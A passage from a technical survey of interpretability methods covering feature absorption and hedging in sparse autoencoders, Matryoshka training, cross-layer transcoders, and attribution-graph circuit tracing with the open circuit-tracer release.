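A small example shows why training favors absorption. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ represents a general concept, such as "starts with S", and $c$ represents what is specific to "short". Suppose 40% of inputs are $p$, 10% are $p+c$, and the rest are zero, so the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

The dictionary has two latents. In the solution a person would want, one latent reads and writes $p$ and the other reads and writes $c$. In the absorbing solution, the general latent still writes $p$, but its encoder direction is $p-c$. On the input $p$, it computes $p\cdot(p-c)=1$ and fires as before. On $p+c$, it computes $(p+c)\cdot(p-c)=1-1=0$ and does not fire. The specific latent writes $p+c$ by itself.

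| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on $p+c$ | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, but absorption activates fewer latents on average. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption lowers the loss by $0.1\lambda$, so training pushes the model toward it for any positive $\lambda$.

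The L1 penalty has the same effect. Chanin and colleagues prove this by letting the specific latent absorb a share $\delta$ of the general direction. The reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and in the example the penalty is

$$\lambda\,[\,0.4+0.1\,(2-\delta)\,],$$

which falls steadily until absorption is complete. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, so the specific latent would have to fire at $\sqrt2$ to write $p+c$. The penalty then falls only from $0.6\lambda$ to about $0.54\lambda$, but it still falls.

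TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of the $K$ places for another latent, which can then reduce the error elsewhere. The team confirmed this with simulated data, where a TopK-style SAE showed absorption just as an L1 SAE did. By contrast, an L1 SAE trained on four concepts that occurred independently recovered all of them perfectly.

Real concepts vary in strength, and the simulations suggest that this variation makes absorption partial. When the general concept's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on an input that contained both concepts. When the general concept was weak enough, its latent did not fire at all.

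### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, adds a loss for each of several smaller dictionaries inside the full one. The latents have a fixed order, and a prefix of size $m$ is the first $m$ of them. With $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$, the prefix's reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_m=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

and the loss is a weighted sum over the chosen prefix sizes $\mathcal{M}$, the largest of which is the full dictionary:

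$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} w_m\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

Early latents contribute to every term of the loss, while late ones contribute only to the last few. The small prefixes reconstruct best if they contain widely useful concepts, so later latents can represent more specific ones.

In the example, suppose the general latent comes first and the loss of a one-latent prefix, with weight $w$, is added to the full dictionary's loss. On the input $p+c$, the prefix has a squared error of 1 if the general latent writes $p$, because $c$ is missing. If absorption leaves the general latent inactive, all of $p+c$ is missing and the error is 2. Since 10% of inputs are of this kind, absorption now adds $0.1w$ to the average loss and still removes $0.1\lambda$, so it lowers the total only if $\lambda$ is greater than $w$.

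The threshold is this sharp only when the penalty counts active latents. With an L1 penalty, absorbing a share $\delta$ subtracts $0.1\lambda\delta$ from the loss and adds $0.1w\delta^2$, so a small amount of absorption always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when the share is $\lambda/2w$ (up to a maximum of 1).

The order of the latents also matters. The prefix losses protect a general latent only if some prefix contains it without the specific one, so two latents that fall between the same two cutoffs can still absorb each other. A commenter on the first published version worried that a specific concept might be so strong that the autoencoder learns it first. If the general concept has strength 2 on 30% of inputs, leaving it out adds $0.3\times2^2=1.2$ to the average squared error. Leaving out a specific concept with strength 10 on 15% of inputs would add $0.15\times10^2=15$, so the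 specific latent would come first and could absorb the general one. Nobody knows how often real models have concepts like this.

### Two independent versions and a joint paper

Two groups independently developed the method and published it under the same name, a week apart, in December 2024. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent often failed to fire on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but its female-words latent still fired on them.

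Nabeshima calculated ten losses for each batch, one for the full dictionary and nine for prefixes of random length. He reused computation between the prefixes, so training took only 1.5 times as long as for a standard SAE.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used five fixed prefixes and a larger model. Its SAE had 36,864 latents and read the residual stream at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE's absorption rate was about 0.03, compared with about 0.29 for a standard SAE of the same size. The smallest prefix contained a sixteenth of the latents but about two-thirds of the active ones.

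Bussmann and Nabeshima then joined forces. For the main experiments in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and equally weighted prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The activation function was BatchTopK, which keeps the $B\times K$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The comparison SAEs had the same training data, in the same order, and the same settings. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

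| | Matryoshka | Standard BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The loss in reconstruction is small and expected, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into Gemma, language-model loss rose by about the same amount for both kinds of SAE at higher L0 values. They suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. At low L0, though, the Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse on this measure too.

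They also tested whether latents were combinations of simpler ones, such as a "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for red and for triangles. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first, expecting directions with shared components to be easier to compress. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the standard SAE's decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's.

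Using several prefixes mattered more than the exact number. Three prefixes gave better language-model loss than five but more absorption. Ten prefixes slightly reduced absorption, which is consistent with the argument about cutoffs, but significantly worsened language-model loss and automated interpretability scores.

Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other kinds of SAE on models that play chess and Othello, and did somewhat worse at high L0. In these games, researchers know which concepts are needed to describe the board.

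### The SAEBench comparison and the first public weights

SAEBench gives a broader picture because it compares seven ways of training an SAE. For SAEs with 65K latents on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka version was best on five of the eight measures when L0 was between 40 and 200. Two of the five were absorption and sparse probing. The other three test whether a few latents contain a concept completely and contain little else:

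- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. The test is whether zeroing a few gender latents makes the classifier better at recognizing professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one category and checks that only that category's classifier gets worse.
- RAVEL replaces some of the latent values for one city with another's. A good dictionary makes it possible to convince the model that Paris is in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.

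The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grew as dictionaries expanded from 4K to 65K latents. Absorption increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs and more in every other kind. Their scores for removing spurious correlations generally rose, while scores for the other SAEs mostly fell.

These results depend on sparsity and model size. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest. At an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven on the trade-off between sparsity and language-model loss. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of concepts such as professions.

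The evidence is strongest for absorption, where the gap is very large and both of the original groups saw an improvement. It is weaker for sparse probing, where all the SAEs scored within a narrow range and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found mixed results a few months earlier. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both papers, so SAEBench is not an independent check. The absorption score covers only spelling, so it is limited evidence of whether Matryoshka training keeps general latents intact for more abstract concepts.

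SAEBench was also the main early source of public Matryoshka weights. Its collection of more than 200 SAEs includes Matryoshka versions with 4K, 16K and 65K latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Because they cover only one layer of each model, they are suitable for comparing training methods but not for following a computation through a model. Nabeshima and Bussmann's group both published their training code. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for its second suite, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

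### Hedging

Matryoshka training rests on the assumption that a small dictionary learns clean general concepts when it has no room for specific ones. David Chanin, who led the absorption paper, tested this shortly after Nabeshima's post and reported in a comment that the assumption was false. His one-latent SAE, trained on a general concept and two specific ones, learned the general direction plus some of each specific direction.

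Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect and studied it in detail in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging occurs when a dictionary has a latent for one concept but none for a related one, and reduces its error by mixing part of the missing concept into the existing latent.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose the one-latent prefix fires at 1 whenever $p$ is present, and writes $p+ac$. On the input $p$ the squared error is $a^2$, and on $p+c$ it is $(1-a)^2$, so the average error is

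$$0.4\,a^2+0.1\,(1-a)^2.$$

A clean latent, with $a=0$, has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.08, when $a=0.2$ and the latent outputs $p+0.2c$. This is the average of the inputs on which it fires, a fifth of which contain $c$. If the latent can also fire more strongly on $p+c$ than on $p$, the best mixture contains slightly more of the specific concept, about $p+0.24c$. In a simulation with the same proportion, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one.

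A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the clean one. Hedging can also occur when neither concept implies the other. When two concepts tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other. When they tended to occur together, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing, because a mixed latent would have fired on extra inputs. Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for both kinds of correlation, but a second latent also makes absorption possible when one concept implies the other. A wider dictionary therefore tends to have less hedging and more absorption.

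To look for hedging in real SAEs, the team added new latents, which should remove their concepts from the old latents if the old latents were hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both it and the original SAE on another 250 million tokens. They measured how much of the difference between the two versions' decoder directions for the old latents lay along the new latents, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

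The tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B covered SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE showed some. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one whose component in the new latent's direction shrank most was for "rel", an attribute used in these and other kinds of links.

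This is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs because their inner prefixes are narrow dictionaries. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe.

Someone replying to Chanin's original comment questioned whether all of this mixing is a fault. If the specific concepts are common, the inputs containing the general concept form a few clusters that point in similar directions, and a latent that means "one of these clusters" would reasonably point towards their average. A little mixing may do little harm to someone who wants to detect the general concept. It does more harm to someone who adds the latent's direction to the model's activations to change its behavior, because this adds the specific concepts too.

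### Balancing the prefixes

Hedging adds part of the specific concept to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose giving the inner prefixes less weight so that the two effects roughly cancel.

The example gives an idea of the trade-off. In the full dictionary, the second latent can supply the missing $(1-a)c$ on the input $p+c$, but nothing removes the unwanted $ac$ on the input $p$. The full dictionary's loss is therefore $0.4a^2$. Adding the prefix's loss with weight $w$ and minimizing the total gives

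$$a=\frac{0.2\,w}{0.8+w}.$$

The general latent contains about 0.11 of $c$ with equal weights ($w=1$) and about 0.05 with $w=0.25$. Lowering $w$ reduces hedging, but absorption becomes favorable once $\lambda$ exceeds $w$, so it also lowers the $\lambda$ at which absorption is favored.

In a simulation with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the specific concepts had different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50% of the general concept's occurrences), no single weight worked for all of them. At the best setting, the general latent still contained some of the most common specific concept and was partly suppressed by the rarest.

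The team tested this on Gemma 2 2B by training SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each prefix had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight, and the team trained ten SAEs for each fraction. SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both standard SAEs and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, while absorption remained low. Scores for removing spurious correlations were better with more weight on the inner prefixes, and the team couldn't explain why this test disagreed with targeted probe perturbation, which is similar.

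Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and decided against them. Weighting each prefix by the number of latents it added improved language-model loss but worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. With five prefixes, that rule gives the smallest one about 6% of the weight given to the full dictionary, nearly the same as a fraction of 0.5 in the later experiment. The two findings are compatible, since moderately reducing the smaller prefixes' weights seems to help, while a large reduction brings back much of the absorption the prefixes were meant to prevent.

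### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

Matryoshka training always orders latents from general to specific, because the loss requires it. If that order reflects how the model organizes concepts, separate training runs should find mostly the same general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the loss does not guarantee this across runs or sparsity levels.

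Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a related expectation on SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate more latents without turning off those for "shovel". They built 200 series of phrases by putting up to five adjectives before a noun, placed each phrase in the same short sentence, and recorded which latents fired on the noun. Some of the noun's original latents stopped firing when adjectives were added. In simulations with known concepts, however, a sufficiently wide SAE had kept most of the original latents active.

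Bolik and colleagues conclude that outside idealized settings, active latents don't behave like a list of the concepts present. The result doesn't show that the dictionary is always at fault. Attention brings information about the adjective into the noun's residual stream, so the model may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", and a latent could stop firing because of that change.

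## Cross-layer transcoders and the first open circuit-tracing release (spring 2025)

Matryoshka training helps with latents that miss cases within one layer, but a concept can still appear as a separate latent in many layers, which makes circuits hard to read. Anthropic addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic proposed the design in 2024, used it in a full method for tracing computations in March 2025, and released tools for applying that method to small open models in May.

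### Why circuits fill up with duplicates

Superposition can spread a concept over layers as well as neurons. In this cross-layer superposition, several consecutive layers each add part of the concept to the residual stream. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a separate latent for the concept in each of those layers, because its latents write only to the output of the layer they read from.

Part of the repetition comes from the growth of the residual stream, whose length increases exponentially from layer to layer in many models. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so a direction of length 1 that is a tenth of the stream at length 10 is only a fortieth at length 40. Later layers can barely detect it unless the layers in between amplify it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model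 should complete with "Denmark". With PLTs, the paper reports a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. With a CLT, latents in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

Merging the duplicates makes a circuit shorter and easier to trace. If the PLT for one layer lacks a Copenhagen latent, the chain breaks there and a researcher can't follow it further back. But when each layer uses the previous layer's output, the chain may be a real sequence of steps, which a CLT leaves out. In the PLT version, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other in later layers. The CLT showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

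### The equations and what they cost

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^{\ell}$ that MLP's output. The CLT has one encoder per layer, and it predicts each output by adding up contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$z^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}.$$

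A latent at layer 3 therefore has one encoder direction and one activation per token, but a different decoder direction for layer 3, layer 4 and so on to the last layer. All the layers train together on a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert D_i^{\ell}\rVert\,z_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $D_i^{\ell}$ is all of a latent's decoder directions joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant. As its input grows from 0, tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It equals about 0.10 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3, so doubling the activation of a latent that already fires strongly adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas it would double that latent's L1 penalty. The tanh penalty roughly counts active latents, but unlike a count it has a slope that gradient descent can use. Multiplying the activation by the length of $D_i^{\ell}$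 keeps the penalty from falling when activations shrink and decoder directions lengthen to compensate.

The penalty also favors merging latents across layers. If seven layers each write the same concept strongly, PLTs need seven active latents and incur a total penalty of about $7\lambda$. A CLT can use one latent with seven decoder directions, which reduces the penalty to about $\lambda$.

Cross-layer transcoders need more decoders than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of the same width. A model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ cross-layer decoder matrices. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, that is 351, compared with 26 for PLTs. Both designs have 26 encoders.

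Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on 1 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint post by researchers from five organizations, points out that a CLT has to hold all its layers in memory at once, whereas PLTs can be trained a few layers at a time. Saving the activations for 1 billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters would also take more than 130 terabytes, so most groups have to generate activations during training.

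### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph records how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the predicted token. It can help distinguish between two ways a model might complete the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might use a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

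Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, in which the CLT replaces every MLP while attention works as usual. They tested this on 18L, an 18-layer research model that Anthropic has not released. Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that 18L completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a model whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining individual answers, because small errors in early layers change what later layers receive.

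They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model and record how strongly each attention head attends to each token, the factors by which the model normalizes the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction. If the true output on the token "Dallas" is $(3,\,1)$ and the CLT predicts $(2.5,\,1.2)$, the difference is $(0.5,\,-0.2)$. The local model adds this difference back as a constant and keeps the attention and normalization values fixed, so its activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the CLT approximates the MLPs well.

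The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the latents active on each token and the likely next tokens, plus an error node for each of the added differences. Error nodes feed into later nodes but have no inputs or description, so a path traced back to one ends there.

With attention and normalization fixed, everything between two latents is linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

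$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top}J_{\ell}\,e_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction, and $J_{\ell}$ is a matrix that combines every route between them, both straight up the residual stream and through attention heads. The rule extends the one that Dunefsky and colleagues used for per-layer transcoders. What is new is the sum over layers.

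For example, suppose a latent at layer 3 fires at 2 and writes $(1,0)$ at layer 3, $(1,1)$ at layer 4 and $(0,1)$ at layer 5. A target latent on the same token reads at layer 6 with encoder direction $(0.5,\,1)$. Ignoring attention and normalization, the three written directions add up to $(2,2)$. The dot product of this sum with the encoder direction is 3, so the edge weight is $2\times3=6$. Anything the source writes at layer 6 or later has no effect on the edge, because the target has already read the stream. A per-layer latent that wrote only $(1,0)$ would contribute 1, and latents in layers 4 and 5 would have to supply the rest.

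One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target, so computation grows with the number of active latents, not the number of pairs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, $A^3$ covers paths of three, and the total influence of one node on another along all paths is

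$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

They rank the nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of that influence. They then prune the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

A person then reads the texts that activate each remaining latent, labels it, and groups latents with the same role into "supernodes". In a graph for an acronym, for example, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D mattered, so the team treated them as one. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on the judgment of the person who drew it.

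Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for the Dallas prompt in *circuit-tracer*, using a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, and found a group of Texas latents between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic had earlier found the same intermediate step in its own models. But Lindsey and colleagues also saw shortcut paths in Gemma straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the two strategies.

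### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model need testing. The usual test is to change some latents and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

A CLT latent writes to many layers. Adding its decoder directions at each one could count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already alter what the MLP at layer 3 computes. Ameisen and colleagues instead choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them fixed. The model runs normally after that range.

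Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas example with the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes similar tests on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the Texas step produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" step produced "Texas".

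These results are good evidence that the Texas latents determine which state's capital the model names. They are weaker evidence of the exact strength of each connection, because factors of −4 and 10 go far beyond normal activation levels. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly large changes, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. With attention frozen, an intervention almost always confirms a direct edge between two latents, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The test is more informative when it checks effects further along the path.

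An arithmetic example shows both the value and the limits of such tests. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size was still right, but the last digit was the one that adding 9 and 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

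In a broader check on 18L, the team took 20 prompts, switched off each latent in the graph in turn, and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between the graph's influence values and the actual changes was 0.72. The team also disturbed 18L and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

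### How much of the computation a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens through latents rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

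Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its own input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Only $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ of the influence goes back to the tokens, so the replacement score is 0.4. The output has weight 1 and the latent has weight 0.8, so completeness is

$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.5}{1+0.8}\approx0.67.$$

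The team compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, 18L, using 10 million latents in total for each approach. They give figures for two example prompts: "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", and an analogy about capital cities.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness ("telephone" prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
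| Replacement score ("telephone" prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length from tokens to output (capital analogy) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are nearly the same, but the replacement scores are far apart, and path length probably explains much of this. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, a two-step path traces 64% of the influence back to the tokens, and a four-step path traces only 41%. This evidence suggests that the CLT's main advantage is needing fewer steps, since each step is only slightly better explained.

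Across 260 test prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) improved attribution graphs more, on average, than any other change of method. Adding latents gave large but diminishing gains. CLTs also had lower reconstruction error and better automated interpretability scores than PLTs.

The third option in the comparison was the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, since stronger activations tend to be easier to interpret. For the graphs, they chose the threshold at which neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability as the team's smallest dictionaries. Both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons, though the team still expected graphs made from neurons to give useful insights.

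A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs with the same number of latents. 18L has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT has nine times as many decoder weights as PLTs of the same width. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and comparable on others. CLTs were not clearly better on faithfulness, the degree to which a dictionary's description of the computation matches the steps the original model takes. When the team perturbed the models, PLTs had a smaller error than CLTs one layer later, but their errors then grew slightly faster. All these tests used a private model, so outsiders could check the comparison only by training CLTs on open models, which several groups soon did.

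### The open release

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia added a web interface for it. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in Anthropic's fellowship program, and the interface to Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Circuit-tracer needs only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. It computes the graph for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Users can then prune the graph, label and group its nodes, and change latents to test their interpretation. Earlier open-source software for finding such circuits required a dataset and a performance metric for each task. It worked with models of up to 2 billion parameters, while circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14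 billion. Circuit-tracer can trace Gemma 2 2B on Google Colab's free GPUs. Neuronpedia's interface requires no programming, and by August people had generated more than 7,000 graphs there.

The first release supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) rather than CLTs. For Gemma, it used the transcoders that Google had published with Gemma Scope in 2024, and for Llama it used new ones with ReLU activations. In those first months, users therefore made graphs with Anthropic's tracing method but without CLTs, which are designed to remove duplicate features across layers.

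Version 0.2 of the library, which Lin announced on 6 August 2025, added CLTs for both models. Hanna and Piotrowski had also trained PLTs for Qwen3 4B, an Alibaba model that can write out its reasoning before answering. The sizes below come from *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on PyPI (the main index of Python software), and from Neuronpedia's entries for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

| Model | Type | Latents | Activation function | Available |
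|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT, from Gemma Scope | 16K per layer | JumpReLU | May 2025 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 426K in total, about 16K per layer | ReLU | August 2025 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 2.5M in total, about 98K per layer | ReLU | August 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 524K in total, about 33K per layer | ReLU | August 2025 |
| Qwen3 4B | PLT | 163,840 per layer | ReLU | August 2025 |

By November, Hanna and colleagues had listed ReLU transcoders for every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, except mixture-of-experts models. All the Qwen3 transcoders were per-layer.

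The larger Gemma CLT has 351 decoders. Each has about 98,000 columns of 2,304 numbers, so together they contain about 80 billion weights, about thirty times as many as Gemma 2 2B. Circuit-tracer therefore leaves the decoders on disk and loads parts of them onto the GPU as needed, which keeps memory use close to that of the original model.

The released CLTs also differ from the ones Anthropic tested. They use ReLU where Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, and they are smaller than the 10-million-latent CLT for 18L, so Anthropic's scores for 18L don't apply to them.

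### What an attribution graph leaves out

The largest remaining gap is that a graph, like the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, doesn't explain why an attention head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an example that older methods could explain, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Language models complete it using attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended there because the word before it, "Aunt", matched the current word.

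The graph for a multiple-choice question had the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)" but did not show how Haiku identified B as correct. The team then found three latents that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they mattered. These latents probably direct attention to the correct option, a step the graph could not include. Researchers have since extended the method to attention, and in 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that include it.

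Error nodes can also hide the important part of a circuit. Haiku refused the team's request for malware, which was written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace which words had led to the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this.

Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which it suppresses when a question is about a familiar person. To explain why it makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher needs to know why those latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues handled this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and including any latent that was active on either.

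Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a trace of one run of a program. In principle, the fixed part of each connection between latents could show the general mechanism. For a CLT, this is the dot product of the target's encoder direction with the sum of the source's decoder directions for the layers between them. But with millions of latents sharing one residual stream, many large values are accidental. In a sample of 1,000 latents from 18L, a significant share of even the largest positive connections linked latents that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents fire together removed many of the accidental ones but hid cases in which one latent prevents another from firing.

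Like other dictionaries, CLTs have splitting and absorption. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. Researchers can work around this by manually grouping latents into supernodes, but different latents may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. The team thought that dictionaries would probably need to represent concepts at several levels of generality, and suggested Matryoshka training as one possible approach.

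## What independent tests of cross-layer transcoders found (mid-2025 to early 2026)

When several groups trained both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on open models, CLTs again gave moderately more complete attribution graphs. The results on faithfulness were less favorable, because a CLT can predict every layer's output accurately and still leave out a step in the model's computation.

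### CLTs and PLTs on open models

In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published joint results from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. The core contributors included Lindsey and Ameisen, who were lead authors on Anthropic's original cross-layer transcoder paper, so this was more a replication on public models than an outside check.

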